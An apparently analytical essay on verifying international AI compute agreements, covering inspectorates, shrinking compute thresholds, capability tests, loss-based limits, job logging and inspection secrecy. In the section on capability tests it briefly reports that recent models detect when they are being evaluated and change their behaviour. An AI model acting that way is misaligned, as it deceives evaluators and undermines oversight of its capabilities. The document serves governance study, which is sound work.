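Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors employed by an institution used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors the parties sent to each other. The researchers conclude that an AI agency should monitor compute continuously and use site visits to investigate anything unusual. The data record which methods past inspectorates used, but not whether remote monitoring caught more violations.

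They also want unusual readings to trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, one government usually has to accuse another before a special inspection, and few will accuse a country with a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would remove the need for an accusation, but if a country refused to admit the inspectors, the agency would still have the problem the IAEA has in Iran.

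Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years to check what left the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. If the United States and China made a separate agreement, stationing inspectors at each other's chip factories and data centres might suit them better than a new agency.

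An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff than a nuclear one. The Uppsala researchers estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### A threshold that keeps moving

A fixed limit on compute loses its meaning as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If that continued, developers could reach the same result as the 10²⁶-operation run with much less hardware:

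| Time | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 5 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1 megawatt |

After about eight months, the site would drop below 10 megawatts, where satellite detection becomes unreliable. Compute accounting would also have to become far more precise. After two years, the run would use less than 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours in the country with ten data centres, and 0.2 per cent is about the measurement error that the IAEA expects at a uranium enrichment plant. Newer and faster chips would reduce the run's share further.

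The sixfold rate may not last, but even a much slower one would cause trouble. If efficiency only doubled each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 32,000 to about 700 in five and a half years, the shortest time Ansari gives for developing and deploying secure meters.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If two countries want to stop each other from racing ahead, they can concentrate on the largest projects, because by the time 900 chips are enough to match an old model, the most advanced models will be better. If they want to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability, they have to lower the limit every year and inspect more sites. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed already differ a thousandfold in where a ban would start, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

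On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A limit at that level would have missed these models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, because the statement covered only "most" models.

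Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the advice more credible. The change would help only temporarily, because at a sixfold annual gain, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

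### Thresholds or capability tests

An agreement could instead limit what a model can do. Testers might check whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. Such tests address the danger directly and would apply however efficient the model is.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, still prefer compute as the main trigger, because nobody can write a test for an unforeseen danger. Compute limits also apply before training ends, while a test may catch a dangerous model only after it exists. They would use tests to adjust the limit, with regulators lowering it whenever a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute.

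Tests are becoming less reliable as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Researchers at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models' skill at AI research is also getting harder to measure. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the developer used, which Scher and Thiergart treat as a separate verification problem.

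OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure between the two in November 2026. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports, Pachocki wants developers to compare how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The prediction error, or loss, over n fragments of text is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

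where each p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better training methods reduce the loss, so a limit on loss would register efficiency gains that a limit on operations misses.

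Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss might therefore lead companies to put more effort into that stage, which carries its own safety problems.

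Each measure misses something the others can detect, so an agency would probably need all of them. Compute is most useful for deciding which developers to inspect, because inspectors can estimate it from outside and before training ends. Tests are better for deciding what a model should be allowed to do. Both would still miss a model trained with little compute if its developer never had to submit it for testing.

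### What a count of chips cannot show

Counting chips shows inspectors how much computing took place, but not whether the resulting model will be used to guide a weapon or monitor a population. A significant quantity of plutonium is a concern no matter who owns it, because it is enough for a bomb. A million chip-hours, however, could produce a medical model, a targeting model or one model that does both jobs.

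Running a model for surveillance also takes very little compute. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to process each fragment of text. A security service using it to read ten million messages a day, each 100 fragments long, would need 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a day, which four chips at the rate in the earlier example could perform. Those chips could be in a declared data centre with 50,000 others, and the agency's register would be accurate but would not reveal the surveillance.

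Inspectors could learn more from records of what the computing was used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job with its user, model, data and chip-hours. The companies would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. In the country with ten data centres, 6 per cent would be 65 million chip-hours, almost enough for the original forbidden run.

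Dean and Larsen, however, want to slow AI progress, so their categories separate research that makes models more capable from work such as serving customers. An army that used a finished model to choose targets would count as a customer. The logs would also leave out conversations with customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep, and armed forces could well insist on such terms.

Inspectors would need to distinguish capability research from a company's other work, which is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that counting all of a company's work as capability research would be the simplest rule and the hardest to evade. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can still do safety research and serve the public, but they would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous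 work through. Civilian use would be even harder to distinguish from military use.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule achieves its purpose. An agency that verified compute could support an agreement to slow frontier training. To enforce limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, it would also need to check how police and armies use their systems, including by examining search logs and attack records.

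### Trade secrets, military secrets and privacy

An inspection thorough enough to be convincing would reveal things that companies and governments have good reason to protect. Anthropic and METR encountered this problem in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let METR's staff examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which the company said could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on the missing evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement on those points.

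Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The arrangement is voluntary and limited to evaluators the company accepts, so it is a weaker test than admitting inspectors from a rival country.

The IAEA asks for similar trust. Krawec notes that the agency keeps states' declarations confidential and suggests doing the same for hardware inventories. INFCIRC/153, the agency's model safeguards agreement, requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and forbids it to share what it learns with other states, except for what its Board needs. The agency publishes a conclusion about each group of states but not the accounts behind it. Governments have accepted this for decades, although journalists regularly obtain the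 agency's confidential reports on disputed cases such as Iran.

Confidentiality rules protect an AI company less, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. Inspectors might also be seeking jobs with a competitor. To keep the weights hidden, inspectors could run their program inside a sealed part of the chip and have it report only whether a model passes a test. Ansari finds that this technology exists for single chips but is not ready to verify a training run across thousands of them.

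If an agreement exempted military data centres, a government could move a forbidden project into one, but inspectors allowed inside might learn about weapons research or intelligence work. A state could let inspectors count the chips without showing them what the chips were running, but then nobody could verify how it had used the computing time.

A register of locations could also help an attacker. Iran would face this danger if it declared where its enriched uranium is, and a country that expected a rival to sabotage its AI projects would fear the same from a list of its largest data centres. Scher and Thiergart note that location checks could reveal only a chip's general area. That would be enough to show that the chip had not left the country, but not to guide an inspector to the building.

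Inspection could also put the public at risk. Data centres handle private messages, medical records and business files, and a tap on the network could expose them. Ansari warns that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip register to control who may do large-scale computing. If chips could be switched off remotely, the few countries that make them, mainly the United States, would have that same control. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action and limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

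That limit would leave most universities, hospitals and small companies alone, but it conflicts with the need to keep lowering the threshold. Once 900 chips can do what 32,000 did two years earlier, an agency that wants to prevent the same result has to inspect many more ordinary users of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts in 2023, while 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts.
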